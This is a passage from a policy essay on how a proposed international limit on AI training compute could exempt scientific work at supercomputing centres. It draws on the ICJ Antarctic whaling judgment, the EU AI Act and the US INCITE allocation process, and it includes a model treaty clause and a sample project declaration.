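In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that whether a State's whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", but it declined to define science. It asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. To judge this, it considered the decision to kill whales, the number to be killed and how the planners chose it, the gap between target and catch, the timetable, the published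 results, and cooperation with other scientists.

This test can be applied without knowing what officials privately intended. The judges accepted that governments often have several goals, and that a program can still be research even if an official also wants to keep whalers employed. But such a motive cannot justify killing more whales than the research needs.

JARPA II easily passed the first part of the test, because its scientists were collecting data systematically and could get some of it, such as stomach contents, only from dead whales. The programme failed because of the number of whales involved.

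The planners had calculated how many whales they needed with a standard equation, which Australia did not dispute, but the result depended on the inputs they chose. To detect a 1.5 percent rate of decline in the share of mature females that were pregnant, starting from 90 percent, they needed 663 minke whales a year for a six-year study but only 87 a year for a 12-year study. They chose six years for minke whales and 12 for the other species, even though the programme's chief aims required comparing the three species. Japan gave the court shifting explanations for the choice.

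The sample was too small for fin whales and humpbacks. The planners calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a given change in the age of sexual maturity, but they asked for 50. With such weak data on two of the three species, the judges found it hard to see how a comparison between species could justify 850 minke whales. The plan also barely explained most of the choices behind that number. The judges thought this lack of explanation supported Australia's claim that the figure of about 850 was chosen first and the reasoning was built to fit it.

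The catches weakened Japan's case further. Japanese ships took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. Over seven seasons they killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales, partly because the main ship couldn't haul large fin whales aboard. Japan blamed the shortfall on a fire on board and sabotage by activists, and maintained that a smaller catch could still produce useful results over a longer period. If so, it was unclear why Japan had asked for 850 minke whales, a target it never revised. By the time of the judgment the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims.

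The International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's whaling permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them (*Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014*, 2014). It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for scientific review. The programme therefore fell outside the exemption even though Japan had declared it properly and on time.

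The judges saw no need to decide whether JARPA II was commercial. News reports simplified this. DW's *Japan to resume Antarctic whaling*, for example, reported that the court had called the research a cover for a commercial hunt. Abraham, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, also understood the majority to be denying that the research was genuine, and voted against that finding. The majority's approach is somewhat encouraging for verifiers, because it allowed the judges to reject a programme without proving that anyone had lied.

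The judgment changed Japan's plans less than Australia had hoped. The next programme, NEWREP-A, dropped the two larger species and cut the target to 333 minke whales a year. That was 61 percent below the old target, but only about a quarter below the average catch under JARPA II. The North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission's copy of the *Outline of the Plan for the New Scientific Whale Research Program* (2022) shows that Japan also added an end date, after 12 years.

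An expert panel appointed by the IWC nevertheless found that the proposal contained too little information for a full review, The Conversation's *Killing whales for science* reported. The panel had no power to stop the programme, so Japan revised the plan and went ahead. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the whaling, says the programme's main objectives were to prepare for future commercial whaling of Antarctic minkes. That motive alone did not disqualify the programme under the court's test.

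In December 2018 Japan gave up on the exemption and announced that it would leave the convention and resume commercial whaling (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest*, 2018). The International Whaling Commission's *Withdrawal of the Government of Japan from the International Convention* (2019) confirmed its departure on 1 July 2019. Japan also told the commission that it would continue its Antarctic research by non-lethal methods. This does little to support the claim that the research had required killing hundreds of whales a year, though Japan's aims may have changed once it no longer planned to hunt there.

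Limiting the exemption to research failed as a safeguard here because the government that wanted the whaling also decided what counted as research and how many whales it required. Research whaling produced the same meat as the banned commercial whaling, and that meat was valuable regardless of the quality of the science. Outsiders could criticise the permits but not refuse them. A court did have that power, but it ruled almost four years after the suit began, when most of the whales had already been killed.

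### What carries over to computing

The court's question works well for supercomputers because a verifier need only decide whether the computing time fits the stated aim, not whether the project is good science. The Lincoln Laboratory group's small model, for example, needed at most 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP for one pass through its data. If such a group asked for enough time to perform 10^24 FLOP, that would cover nearly 19,000 passes. The group might have a reason, but it would have to give one, and someone outside its own government should be able to refuse the request before the run starts.

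Several of the treaties' numerical rules can also be applied to shared supercomputers. Small users can be exempt from declarations, as chemists are below 100 grams, if inspectors can check that they are small. Work that closely resembles the banned activity can have a lower threshold for declaration, or have to be declared at any size, as with protective work on nerve agents. Related accounts can be counted together across centres and over several months.

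The chemical treaty's national ceiling of one tonne, perhaps its most useful number, is harder to copy. That limit is workable because legitimate science needs very little sarin, whereas it needs enormous amounts of computing. Perlmutter alone, running at peak for a year, could perform about 70 times the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run, and most of that capacity may go to work that no one wants to restrict. A ceiling would have to apply only to AI training, so the verifier would need to separate training from simulation before adding up the FLOP. The total could also mislead, since a hundred small training runs do not necessarily produce anything as capable as one large run that uses the same total FLOP.

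The greater difficulty is that computation leaves no physical stock to inspect. A chemical inspector who arrives in December can weigh what the site made in March, and a stored mine remains until somebody destroys it. Once a supercomputer finishes a job, its accelerators look the same whether they simulated a monsoon or trained a language model. The job leaves only records, which the operator controls, and perhaps a trained model. The model is a file, so someone can take a copy out of the building while the original stays where it was. Apertus 70B, for example, is 150 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick.

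Computers also change use far faster than chemical plants. The chemical treaty's 180 days' notice makes sense for a facility that needs new pipes and vessels, but an operator can switch a node from weather forecasting to AI training in minutes by starting a different program. At 40 percent efficiency, Alps could complete more than 60 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, one after another, within that notice period. An annual report modeled on the treaty's, due 90 days after the end of the year, could reach the verifier almost 15 months after a run that took less than three days.

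## Choosing what the exemption depends on

Inspectors cannot inspect a computation once it has finished, so an exemption for science has to depend on something people can check before a job starts or while it runs. Negotiators could base it on the institution doing the work, the stated purpose of the work, the absence of any training, the kind of model and data, the amount of computation, or the use of hardware unsuited to large training runs.

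Four cases show how differently these tests work. The simplest is a large climate simulation that involves no learning. The next is ESM2-150M, a protein model with 150 million parameters. Its developers never published how much computation its training took, so *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates it in two ways. Counting six operations per parameter per token gives 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and a comparison with a similar model gives 1.0 × 10^21, about a tenth of the Monitored Threshold.

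The third case, Evo 2, is a much larger model trained on DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a version with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than twice the Strict Threshold. The last case is the Swiss language model Apertus 70B, at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

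The agreement would aim to limit general-purpose AI, so a good exemption would cover the climate simulation and ESM2 but leave Apertus subject to the ban. It would allow Evo 2 under supervision, because the same amount of computing could just as well train a language model.

### Who does the work, and why

An institution's status is easy to prove from its legal form and funding, but it reveals little about the work. An exemption for only universities and public or non-profit laboratories would cover Apertus, the largest of the four training runs, but not ESM2-150M, the smallest, because researchers at Meta trained it. Evo 2 is harder to classify. The non-profit Arc Institute led the project, but according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the model trained for several months on more than 2,000 H100s in a commercial cloud, with help from NVIDIA's engineers.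 A government could also make a frontier project exempt by moving it into a national laboratory.

Researchers can show a scientific purpose with a proposal, the opinion of other scientists and eventually publications. All four cases would pass a purpose test, including Apertus. Japan's whaling showed how broadly a government can interpret a scientific purpose when it judges its own claim. Publications are stronger evidence than proposals but arrive too late to decide an exemption. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) appeared in Nature, after peer review, in March 2026, but the developers had released the model in February 2025. A purpose test would also exclude a drug company that trained a harmless protein model for profit.

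Under Article II of the MIRI draft, inspectors would assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. This avoids arguments about motive and makes violations easier to prove, but a biology group that miscounted its FLOP would face the same presumption.

### What the program does

Exempting work that trains no model is easy to justify. Inspectors can read the source code, see which software libraries it loads and rerun part of the job. If they do this properly, no training run can qualify, but running a finished model still can. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, would allow this for existing models, which he considers safe enough. He argues that if a future model could automate AI research, governments would have to monitor its use too. The main drawback for science is that training ESM2 or any other small model would need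 a separate exemption.

A test based on the model and its data can cover such work. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes biology models by their training data, how developers divide that data into tokens, the architecture and the training objective. A declaration could list the same features. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could interview developers, audit training records and review code. This would be fairly simple for Evo 2, because its developers published the data, the code and the model.

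A treaty that restricted "general-purpose" models could catch Evo 2 by accident unless it specified the data and outputs it covered. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category as frontier language models, and Brixi and colleagues themselves emphasise its "generalist capabilities". They mean that it can predict the effects of mutations on DNA, RNA and proteins in every kind of organism, although it cannot answer a question in English.

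The same test could also let language models through. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes biology models trained from scratch on sequences from systems that add biological data to a language model. If a laboratory fine-tuned a large language model on only protein sequences, its data would look harmless, yet the model might keep most of its general abilities. Developers would therefore have to declare which model they started from. They could also disguise text as DNA. Each DNA letter can carry two bits, so four letters can encode one byte of English text, and a file that looks like a genome could hold a large amount of text. Inspectors would have to compare samples with public genome databases and test saved copies of the model.

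Biological data can also justify stricter rules. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained with six times the compute of the lower threshold. A new order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the concern about biological weapons remains. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data, and confirmed that the model predicts such viruses poorly. An exemption from a limit on general-purpose AI should not override biosecurity rules.

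### How much computing, and on which machines

A compute limit burdens small projects least, because the centre's usage records are enough to clear them. For larger projects, inspectors need other evidence. If only training above 10^22 FLOP needed approval, ESM2 would be exempt, while a ban above 10^24 FLOP would stop both Evo 2 and Apertus. Such limits would affect broad biology models first, because the largest protein language models take about ten times as much computation as the largest specialised ones, such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI. A compute limit would wrongly exempt small training runs that better methods had made dangerous, and runs split between accounts if nobody added up their compute.

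The last option exempts a separate part of the machine on which large training runs are impractical. It might have no accelerators, slow links between nodes or restricted number formats. Inspectors could count the chips, measure the network and seal the equipment instead of judging every job. At its rated speed, the CPU partition of the French machine Joliot-Curie would need 2.6 years to perform 10^24 operations, but only ten days for 10^22. The seals matter because staff can reassign nodes in software, as they did on Alps. This option would disadvantage simulations that need accelerators or fast links. A climate code's nodes constantly exchange results for neighbouring parts of the atmosphere, so a network too slow for training could also be too slow for the simulation.

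The table shows which cases each test would exempt. The last row uses the speed of the Joliot-Curie partition.

| Exemption depends on | Climate simulation | ESM2-150M | Evo 2 | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or non-profit institution | Exempt | Not exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Scientific purpose | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| No training | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
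| Only scientific data, no language model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Training of at most 10^22 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Partition without accelerators | Exempt if the code can run there | Exempt; about a day at peak | Impractical; 6 years at peak | Impractical; 18 years at peak |

The model-and-data test comes closest to the desired result, but it relies on evidence that a developer could fake. Compliance with a compute limit is harder to fake, and the limit would restrict how much a developer could achieve by deception, so it makes sense to combine the two.

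### What the MIRI draft would permit

Article VIII.2 of the MIRI draft permits and encourages application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery. But Article VIII regulates research topics, and VIII.2 does not lift the limits that Article IV sets on the size of training runs. A climate institute that trained a neural weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore violate Article IV, even though VIII.2 permits its research.

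The institute would need an authorisation under Article IV.4, which allows the agreement's technical body to approve training above the Strict Threshold, or to presume approval for runs between the two thresholds. The clause lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, and also covers anything else the body's Director-General deems safe. The United States and China could each veto the decision. The clause contains no criteria for safety, no deadline and no duty to explain a refusal.

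Even an authorised run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, which might have been a problem for Evo 2. Its developers used a new architecture, StripedHyena 2, which processes sequences of a million tokens up to three times as fast as a highly optimised transformer, the standard design for language models. Article VIII.1 restricts methods that would dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop powerful general-purpose AI. StripedHyena 2 was originally meant for biology, but whether it falls under this rule depends on how well it works on text.

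Under Article V.1(a), governments would "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with other computers, apart from supporting equipment. Scher and colleagues compare this to the START I nuclear treaty, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites. At NERSC, it would mean separating Perlmutter's CPU nodes from its accelerated ones, and projects that use both would have to send their data between buildings. The separation would not help an inspector tell AI training from simulations that run on the accelerators. Scher and colleagues concede that it is "not strictly necessary" and may cause more trouble than monitoring a mixed facility. Negotiators could drop the provision for scientific centres without losing much.

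### The European approach

The EU's AI Act exempts research by purpose. Article 2(6) excludes models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research on a model before it goes on the market or into service. These exemptions suit a law about products, since a model that stays in the laboratory can do consumers little harm, but they don't suit a limit on training, which a developer would already have broken before releasing the model. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, a government may be unable to convince others that it has deleted every copy.

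The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but may continue training. Evo 2 and Apertus both took less compute than this to train.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use both computation and output to decide whether a model is general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 would not count despite its size, because it generates DNA. An agreement on training could use a similar test, but it would need better evidence. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent way to check them.

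### Why a fixed limit becomes looser

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation they take. They chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. But training methods and data improve, so a given amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* every year, then after *t* years a limit that still stops the same ability is:

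new limit = original limit ÷ r^t

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, or ninefold over two years. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then match one that used to take 9 × 10^24, which is more than Apertus took. Barnett cites newer estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation, and found yearly reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable and short of data.

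| Yearly reduction | What a 10^24 FLOP run could match after two years | Limit needed to stop the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 times | 10^26 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |

After two years at a rate of ten times a year, the ban would have to start at today's Monitored Threshold. At 60 times a year, it would have to start below the computation used for ESM2-150M.

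These rates come from a period when developers kept building larger models, and they may not hold under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older network design with transformers and learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger runs.

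*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to exploit them, so ability would stagnate once training runs stopped growing. But the paper adds that a lasting limit might lead researchers to make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

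Nobody has measured how fast training methods improve under a cap, so a treaty shouldn't fix a rate in advance. The MIRI draft would ban much of the research that improves training methods, and would let the Director-General change a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, because the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. A threshold has to rise like this to keep singling out the leading models, but a limit intended to hold back a certain ability has to come down over time.

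If negotiators lowered a single limit for all training, they would restrict science for no good reason. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would be legal at first and banned after two years of threefold progress, even if all of that progress had been in language models. Separate limits for language models and scientific models would avoid this.

### Burden and discretion

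A biologist could fairly object that the MIRI draft requires too much of anyone who trains a medium-sized model. The researchers would have to open their code and data to inspectors, get advance approval for a list of small changes they might make during training, hand over saved copies of the model on request, and stop if the inspectors saw worrying behaviour. Evo 2 was first trained on sequences of 8,192 letters, then in stages on longer ones, up to a million. Teams often change their plans for later stages after seeing early results, and a large change would presumably need fresh approval.

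In the draft's defence, few groups would face this oversight. *ProtModernBERT* puts two other protein models, AMPLIFY-120M and ProtBERT, at 1.6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and Article IV.3 would leave both free of oversight. Teams that publish everything, as Evo 2's did, have little confidential material left to protect, but hospitals have patient data. The draft would let inspectors view sensitive data on site, with a log of who saw what and a ban on copying, but patients who agreed to medical research may not have agreed to let inspectors see their data.

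The objection to discretion is harder to answer, because a government could veto a rival's drug project for commercial reasons and call it unsafe. Scher and colleagues argue that verification methods should be flexible because AI changes quickly and unpredictably. This is a good reason to let experts adjust thresholds, but it doesn't justify denying applicants published criteria, a deadline or reasons for a refusal. They also hope that their research restrictions will do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". StripedHyena 2 makes that doubtful, because biologists helped develop this faster method in order to read genomes.

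### A model clause

The following clause combines a compute limit with a test of the model and its data. The figures are illustrative.

1. Work that does not adjust an AI model's parameters is exempt from the limits on training, whatever its size.
2. Training of up to 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. Inspectors count all runs that contribute to the same model as one, wherever they take place.
3. Training of up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP qualifies as scientific if the model starts untrained, learns only from measurements, biological sequences or simulation output, and produces only data of these kinds. Inspectors approve qualifying training within 30 days, or explain in writing which condition it fails.
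4. Any project with enough computer time to exceed 10^22 FLOP declares in advance whether it will train a model. If so, it also declares the starting model, data, encoding, architecture, training method and expected FLOP, and lets inspectors check them.
5. The parties review the figures every year. All other training remains subject to the general limits.

The duty to declare would begin at about 1,400 H100-hours, enough for 10^22 FLOP at the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. A climate group above that level would declare that it trains no models, and ESM2's developers would need no approval. Evo 2 would qualify under paragraph 3, but Apertus would not. The upper limit is somewhat above the compute used to train Evo 2. A developer who passed off a language model as a biology model could use at most three times the compute the ban allows, equivalent to about one year of progress at the threefold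 annual rate.

The clause would still exclude some useful science. Evolla, a model with 80 billion parameters, combines protein sequences and structures with users' written questions, so it would fail paragraph 3. So would any model that learns from scientific papers. The word "measurements" is also vague, since it covers satellite images and, arguably, holiday photographs. A biology project could still develop a faster architecture that others then used for language models. Paragraph 2 would become riskier as small runs produced more capable models, unless the parties agreed to lower its threshold each year.

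A government that wanted to cheat would probably use paragraph 1. It could declare a language model's training run as a climate simulation and avoid showing any training data. Inspectors would then need evidence from the centre's own records, or from the chips, that no training took place.

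## Using peer-reviewed allocations as declarations

Scientists who apply for a large share of a leading supercomputer already describe in writing what they plan to run, usually more than six months before the first job starts. An agreement could base its declarations on these applications and spare researchers a second set of forms. But the applications are meant to help a committee choose the best science, and they leave out most of what a verifier would need to know about a training run.

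The clearest example is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a US Department of Energy programme. It allocates up to 60 percent of the time on two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory.

### From the call to the final report

The INCITE call for 2027 opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. Applicants submitted a narrative of up to 15 pages, a management plan, CVs and a table of milestones. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) lists decisions in November and access from 1 February 2027. Researchers from any country may apply. Many applicants first ask a centre's director for a small amount of time to show that their program runs well on the machine.

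Each application then goes through two reviews (INCITE, 2024). Panels of scientists, one for each discipline, judge the merit of the research. Computing experts, including at least one from each centre, judge whether the software can use the machine efficiently. A committee of the centres' directors and senior staff combines the results, chooses the projects and can give them fewer hours than they requested. The Department of Energy must approve every project.

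INCITE received 142 applications for 2026, its latest completed round, according to Berrill and colleagues. The Oak Ridge centre's announcement gave the total as 143 (OLCF, 2026). INCITE accepted 56 of the 122 new applications, or 46 percent, and 19 of the 20 renewals. Reviewers thought that 88 percent of the applications deserved time, so a refusal usually reflects a shortage of computing hours.

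The next table shows what the 75 projects received, some of which used more than one machine. A node-hour is one node reserved for one hour. A node has four accelerators on Frontier and Polaris (an older Argonne machine) and six on Aurora. The last column is the median award multiplied by the manufacturers' 16-bit peak speeds.

| Machine | Projects | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Median award | Most FLOP the median award could yield |
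|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 50 | 82 million | 37 million | 700,000 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Aurora | 37 | 53 million | 29.3 million | 780,000 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Polaris | 15 | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 150,000 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

Most jobs on Perlmutter are small enough to rule out as frontier AI training, but hardly any of these projects would be. The median award on Frontier could yield almost four times the Strict Threshold, and the median award on Aurora could yield 14 times that threshold.

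Once a project starts, its principal investigator reports every quarter on milestones and publications. Under the Argonne rules in ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*, a team can no longer submit jobs if a report is more than 30 days late, and its members lose their accounts after 90 days. Projects that finish with the 2026 allocation must submit a final report by 15 March 2027. Those with two- or three-year awards must apply for renewal each year.

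### Other programmes

A second Department of Energy programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), distributes 10 to 30 percent of the time on Frontier, Aurora, Polaris and Perlmutter. It favours risky research close to the department's own mission, and its year runs from July to June. In July 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) announced a round in which 56 projects shared 38 million node-hours. Applicants can now ask for up to three years, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

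ACCESS, the National Science Foundation's programme for university supercomputers, requires only a short abstract for its smallest grants but a full proposal and a panel review for its largest. Researchers receive credits, which they later exchange for time on particular machines. Because the choice of accelerators may still be unknown when ACCESS approves a project, a verifier might have to wait until the exchange to calculate a ceiling in FLOP.

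In France, a project can stay below the 50,000 GPU-hours at which GENCI requires a full evaluation and still cross the Monitored Threshold. EuroHPC, the joint European supercomputing programme, runs regular calls with fixed cut-off dates and reviews applications for technical feasibility and scientific merit. It also has separate calls for AI projects. EuroHPC distributes only the European Union's share of each machine. On LUMI in Finland, that share is about half, and the countries that helped pay for the machine allocate the rest through their own procedures.

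### What an application already contains

The left column of the next table lists what a treaty declaration would need, including the items in the model clause above. The other columns draw on INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* and on its blank application form for the 2026 round (INCITE, 2025).

| A declaration needs | An INCITE application states | Missing |
|---|---|---|
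| People | Investigators, with CVs and roles | Users who join later |
| Purpose | Scientific question and expected advance | Nothing |
| Computer time | Node-hours for each milestone | Total across all centres |
| Job sizes | Nodes and hours for large runs, and which of them use GPUs | Nothing for large runs |
| Software | Codes, libraries and AI frameworks | Source code |
| Data | Storage, transfers in and out, plans to publish | Number of training tokens, encoding |
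| Schedule | Start and end date of each milestone | Dates of training runs |
| Model | A free description, if the project uses AI | Parameters, architecture, starting model |
| Size of training | Nothing | Planned FLOP |
| Finished weights | Only as part of data that leaves the centre | Who receives a copy |

Applicants must leave out their citizenship, which the centres check separately when they vet users.

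The missing items matter most for projects that adapt an existing model. Berkeley Lab's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* lists an award of 200,000 node-hours on Frontier to develop clinical language models. At 40 percent efficiency, that award would provide 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the team used it all to train one model from scratch, the run would fall below the MIRI draft's ban and need only approval and monitoring. If the team used it all to continue training a published model, the run would be more than four times the limit on post-training. INCITE does not ask which model a project starts from, so its files might not show which rule applied.

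Applicants could supply most of these figures without much work. Léobet and colleagues report that the Lucie team prepared its whole training text before it began to train, and that this preparation took 383 hours on 40 CPU cores. A team that works in this order knows its token count before it uses any GPU-hours. AI applicants to INCITE may already report how many training samples their program processes per second. A reviewer can multiply that speed by the planned hours to find the most data the run could use, and would then need only the number of parameters to estimate the FLOP.

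### A sample declaration

In this invented example, a university group wants to find solid materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. It plans to simulate millions of candidate structures and train a small model on the results so that later searches can skip the slow simulation. A treaty would add the entries below the row on milestones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People | One principal investigator and four co-investigators at two universities |
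| Question | Which solids conduct lithium ions well enough for a battery? |
| Machine and time | Frontier, 600,000 node-hours: 590,000 for simulation and 10,000 for training |
| Software | A quantum chemistry code; PyTorch |
| Jobs | Simulation: 59 jobs on 2,000 nodes for 5 hours each. Training: 20 jobs on 100 nodes for 5 hours each |
| Data | 6 million structures from the project's simulations and 24 million from public databases |
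| Milestones | Simulations finished in July, training in September, publication in December |
| Starting model | None; training starts from random values |
| Model | Graph network with 200 million parameters |
| Training data | 30 million structures with 60 atoms on average, used 20 times: 3.6 × 10^10 atoms |
| Planned FLOP | 1.3 × 10^21 for the final run; 5.2 × 10^21 including trials |
| Finished weights | One file of 0.8 gigabytes, released publicly; its digital fingerprint goes to the verifier |
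| Time at other centres | None |

A graph network treats a material as a set of atoms that exchange information with their neighbours. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token does not fit it well, because the network applies many of its parameters once for each neighbour. With about 30 neighbours per atom, a cautious estimate is:

6 × (2 × 10^8) × (3.6 × 10^10) × 30 = 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

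Trials with different settings add three times as much. The total of 5.2 × 10^21 operations is about half the Monitored Threshold, so the training needs no approval under the MIRI draft. To check the estimate, inspectors could run the program on a few hundred structures and count the operations.

The training jobs would use about 9 percent of the accelerators' peak speed, which is plausible for a research code. But at 40 percent efficiency, the same 10,000 node-hours would yield 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. A verifier should worry far more about the simulation, because its 590,000 node-hours are declared as involving no AI but would be enough for a training run of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the same efficiency.

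The simulation figures allow about six minutes on one node for each new structure. Another materials scientist could at least check whether that is reasonable by simulating a few structures. INCITE's scientific reviewers already judge whether applicants have estimated their needs properly, which is close to the test that the International Court of Justice applied to Japan's whale catch.

### What the reviewers do not look for

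Reviewers might approve a prohibited training run because it was good research. INCITE (2026) asks its scientific panels about the importance of the work, the methods, the team and the size of the request, but not about any limit on AI. Technical reviewers, who use a separate list (INCITE, 2026), favour projects that need either about 20 percent of the machine or hardware they cannot get elsewhere. A project to train a large language model would do well by that standard, since it needs thousands of accelerators and a fast network.

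A verifier could often spot this failure in the application itself, which would request more than about 180,000 node-hours on Frontier (enough for 10^24 FLOP at peak) and list AI software but give no model size. The fix is to add the missing fields and have a separate official check them before the award. That official should be able to delay a project but not influence its scientific ranking, or applicants will come to see the check as another competition for node-hours.

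### Time that no panel reviews

The directors of the two centres control up to 10 percent of the computing time and can award it at any point in the year. ALCF does not require reports from the projects that receive these awards. Most awards are at most a few thousand node-hours, for preparing and testing programs, but about 1,800 node-hours on Frontier could yield 10^22 FLOP at peak. A director could therefore give a team enough time to cross the Monitored Threshold without consulting a panel. The director's whole reserve on Frontier is about 6 million node-hours, or up to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

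Companies that pay for time at INCITE go through the same review panels and file the same reports as everyone else. But applicants may not put proprietary information in a proposal, and they have to arrange a nondisclosure agreement if reviewers need to see any. A paid project with a vague description is therefore the likely warning sign. A company could give inspectors the model's size and starting point under the same kind of agreement.

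Time that belongs to local owners is harder to trace. An agreement that required declarations only from a centre's main research programme would have missed Apertus, although its developers hid nothing. The duty to declare should therefore apply to everyone who uses a machine, whichever programme or owner granted the time. An inspector could then check that the year's hours add up:

total node-hours = reviewed projects + directors' awards + owners' use + tests, repairs and idle time

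On Frontier the last term is large. Its 9,856 nodes could supply 86 million node-hours a year. INCITE's 37 million are 60 percent of the time available for award, so that total is only about 62 million. Much of the difference must be maintenance, faults and idle nodes, but the centre would have to show this from its logs. INCITE also lets teams that have used up their award continue at lower priority, so an award is not a firm limit on what a project can compute.

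### Projects that change direction

Research plans change for good reasons, and the programmes allow for it. The principal investigator can approve new users and divide the hours among subgroups. INCITE (2026) tells reviewers that it typically grants first-year projects a second year unless the scope has changed significantly or the team is unlikely to make good use of the machine. It has refused some renewals because the new work no longer met its criteria.

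These checks are too slow to enforce a limit on training. Suppose the battery group dropped its simulations and trained a language model on 2,000 nodes. At 40 percent efficiency, the run would reach 10^24 FLOP in nine or ten days. The next quarterly report might be almost three months away, and Argonne's rules would let the team keep submitting jobs for another 30 days if the report was late. The records would eventually show missed milestones, a smaller dataset than planned and a chain of long jobs where the team had declared many short ones.

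A sudden burst of activity would prove little, because the centres' rules give teams that have fallen behind a reason to use as many hours as they can before certain deadlines. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, an INCITE project that has used less than 15 percent of its hours by 1 May can lose up to 15 percent of the remainder. If the battery group were at Argonne and had used 60,000 of its 600,000 node-hours by then, it could lose 81,000. ALCC takes back unused hours in November and March.

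An agreement could require teams to amend the declaration before they start any training it does not cover. Small changes, such as 10 percent more data, should need only a notice. A new starting model, a switch to text or a planned total above the next threshold should need a fresh check. The scheduling software could then refuse any large job that is not linked to a line of the declaration. This would prevent honest mistakes, but a team could still link a training job to the line for simulation.

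### A government that reviews itself

All these repairs depend on officials who want to find violations. At INCITE, the laboratories' managers choose the projects and a government department approves them. If that government wanted to train a prohibited model at Oak Ridge, it could write an excellent application for a climate simulation and get it through a real review panel. The file would contain no sign of the deception. Evidence might appear later, if the promised climate data were never published or the jobs didn't use the machine the way a climate code would.

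INCITE already lets researchers based outside the United States read its applications. According to its policies, they typically make up 10 to 15 percent of the scientific panels. This precedent shows that a national laboratory can let outsiders read detailed plans without harm. But the review isn't verification, because INCITE picks the reviewers and they never see the machine's records.

Inspectors appointed by the other parties would need to receive the declaration when the team files it and be free to choose which projects to examine. They would also need the power, which the whaling experts lacked, to stop a large run until their questions were answered. Even then, a declaration only records what the team intends to do. It is useful mainly because it commits the government to specific numbers, such as 59 simulation jobs of five hours each, which inspectors can compare with what the machine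 did.

### Which parts could be public

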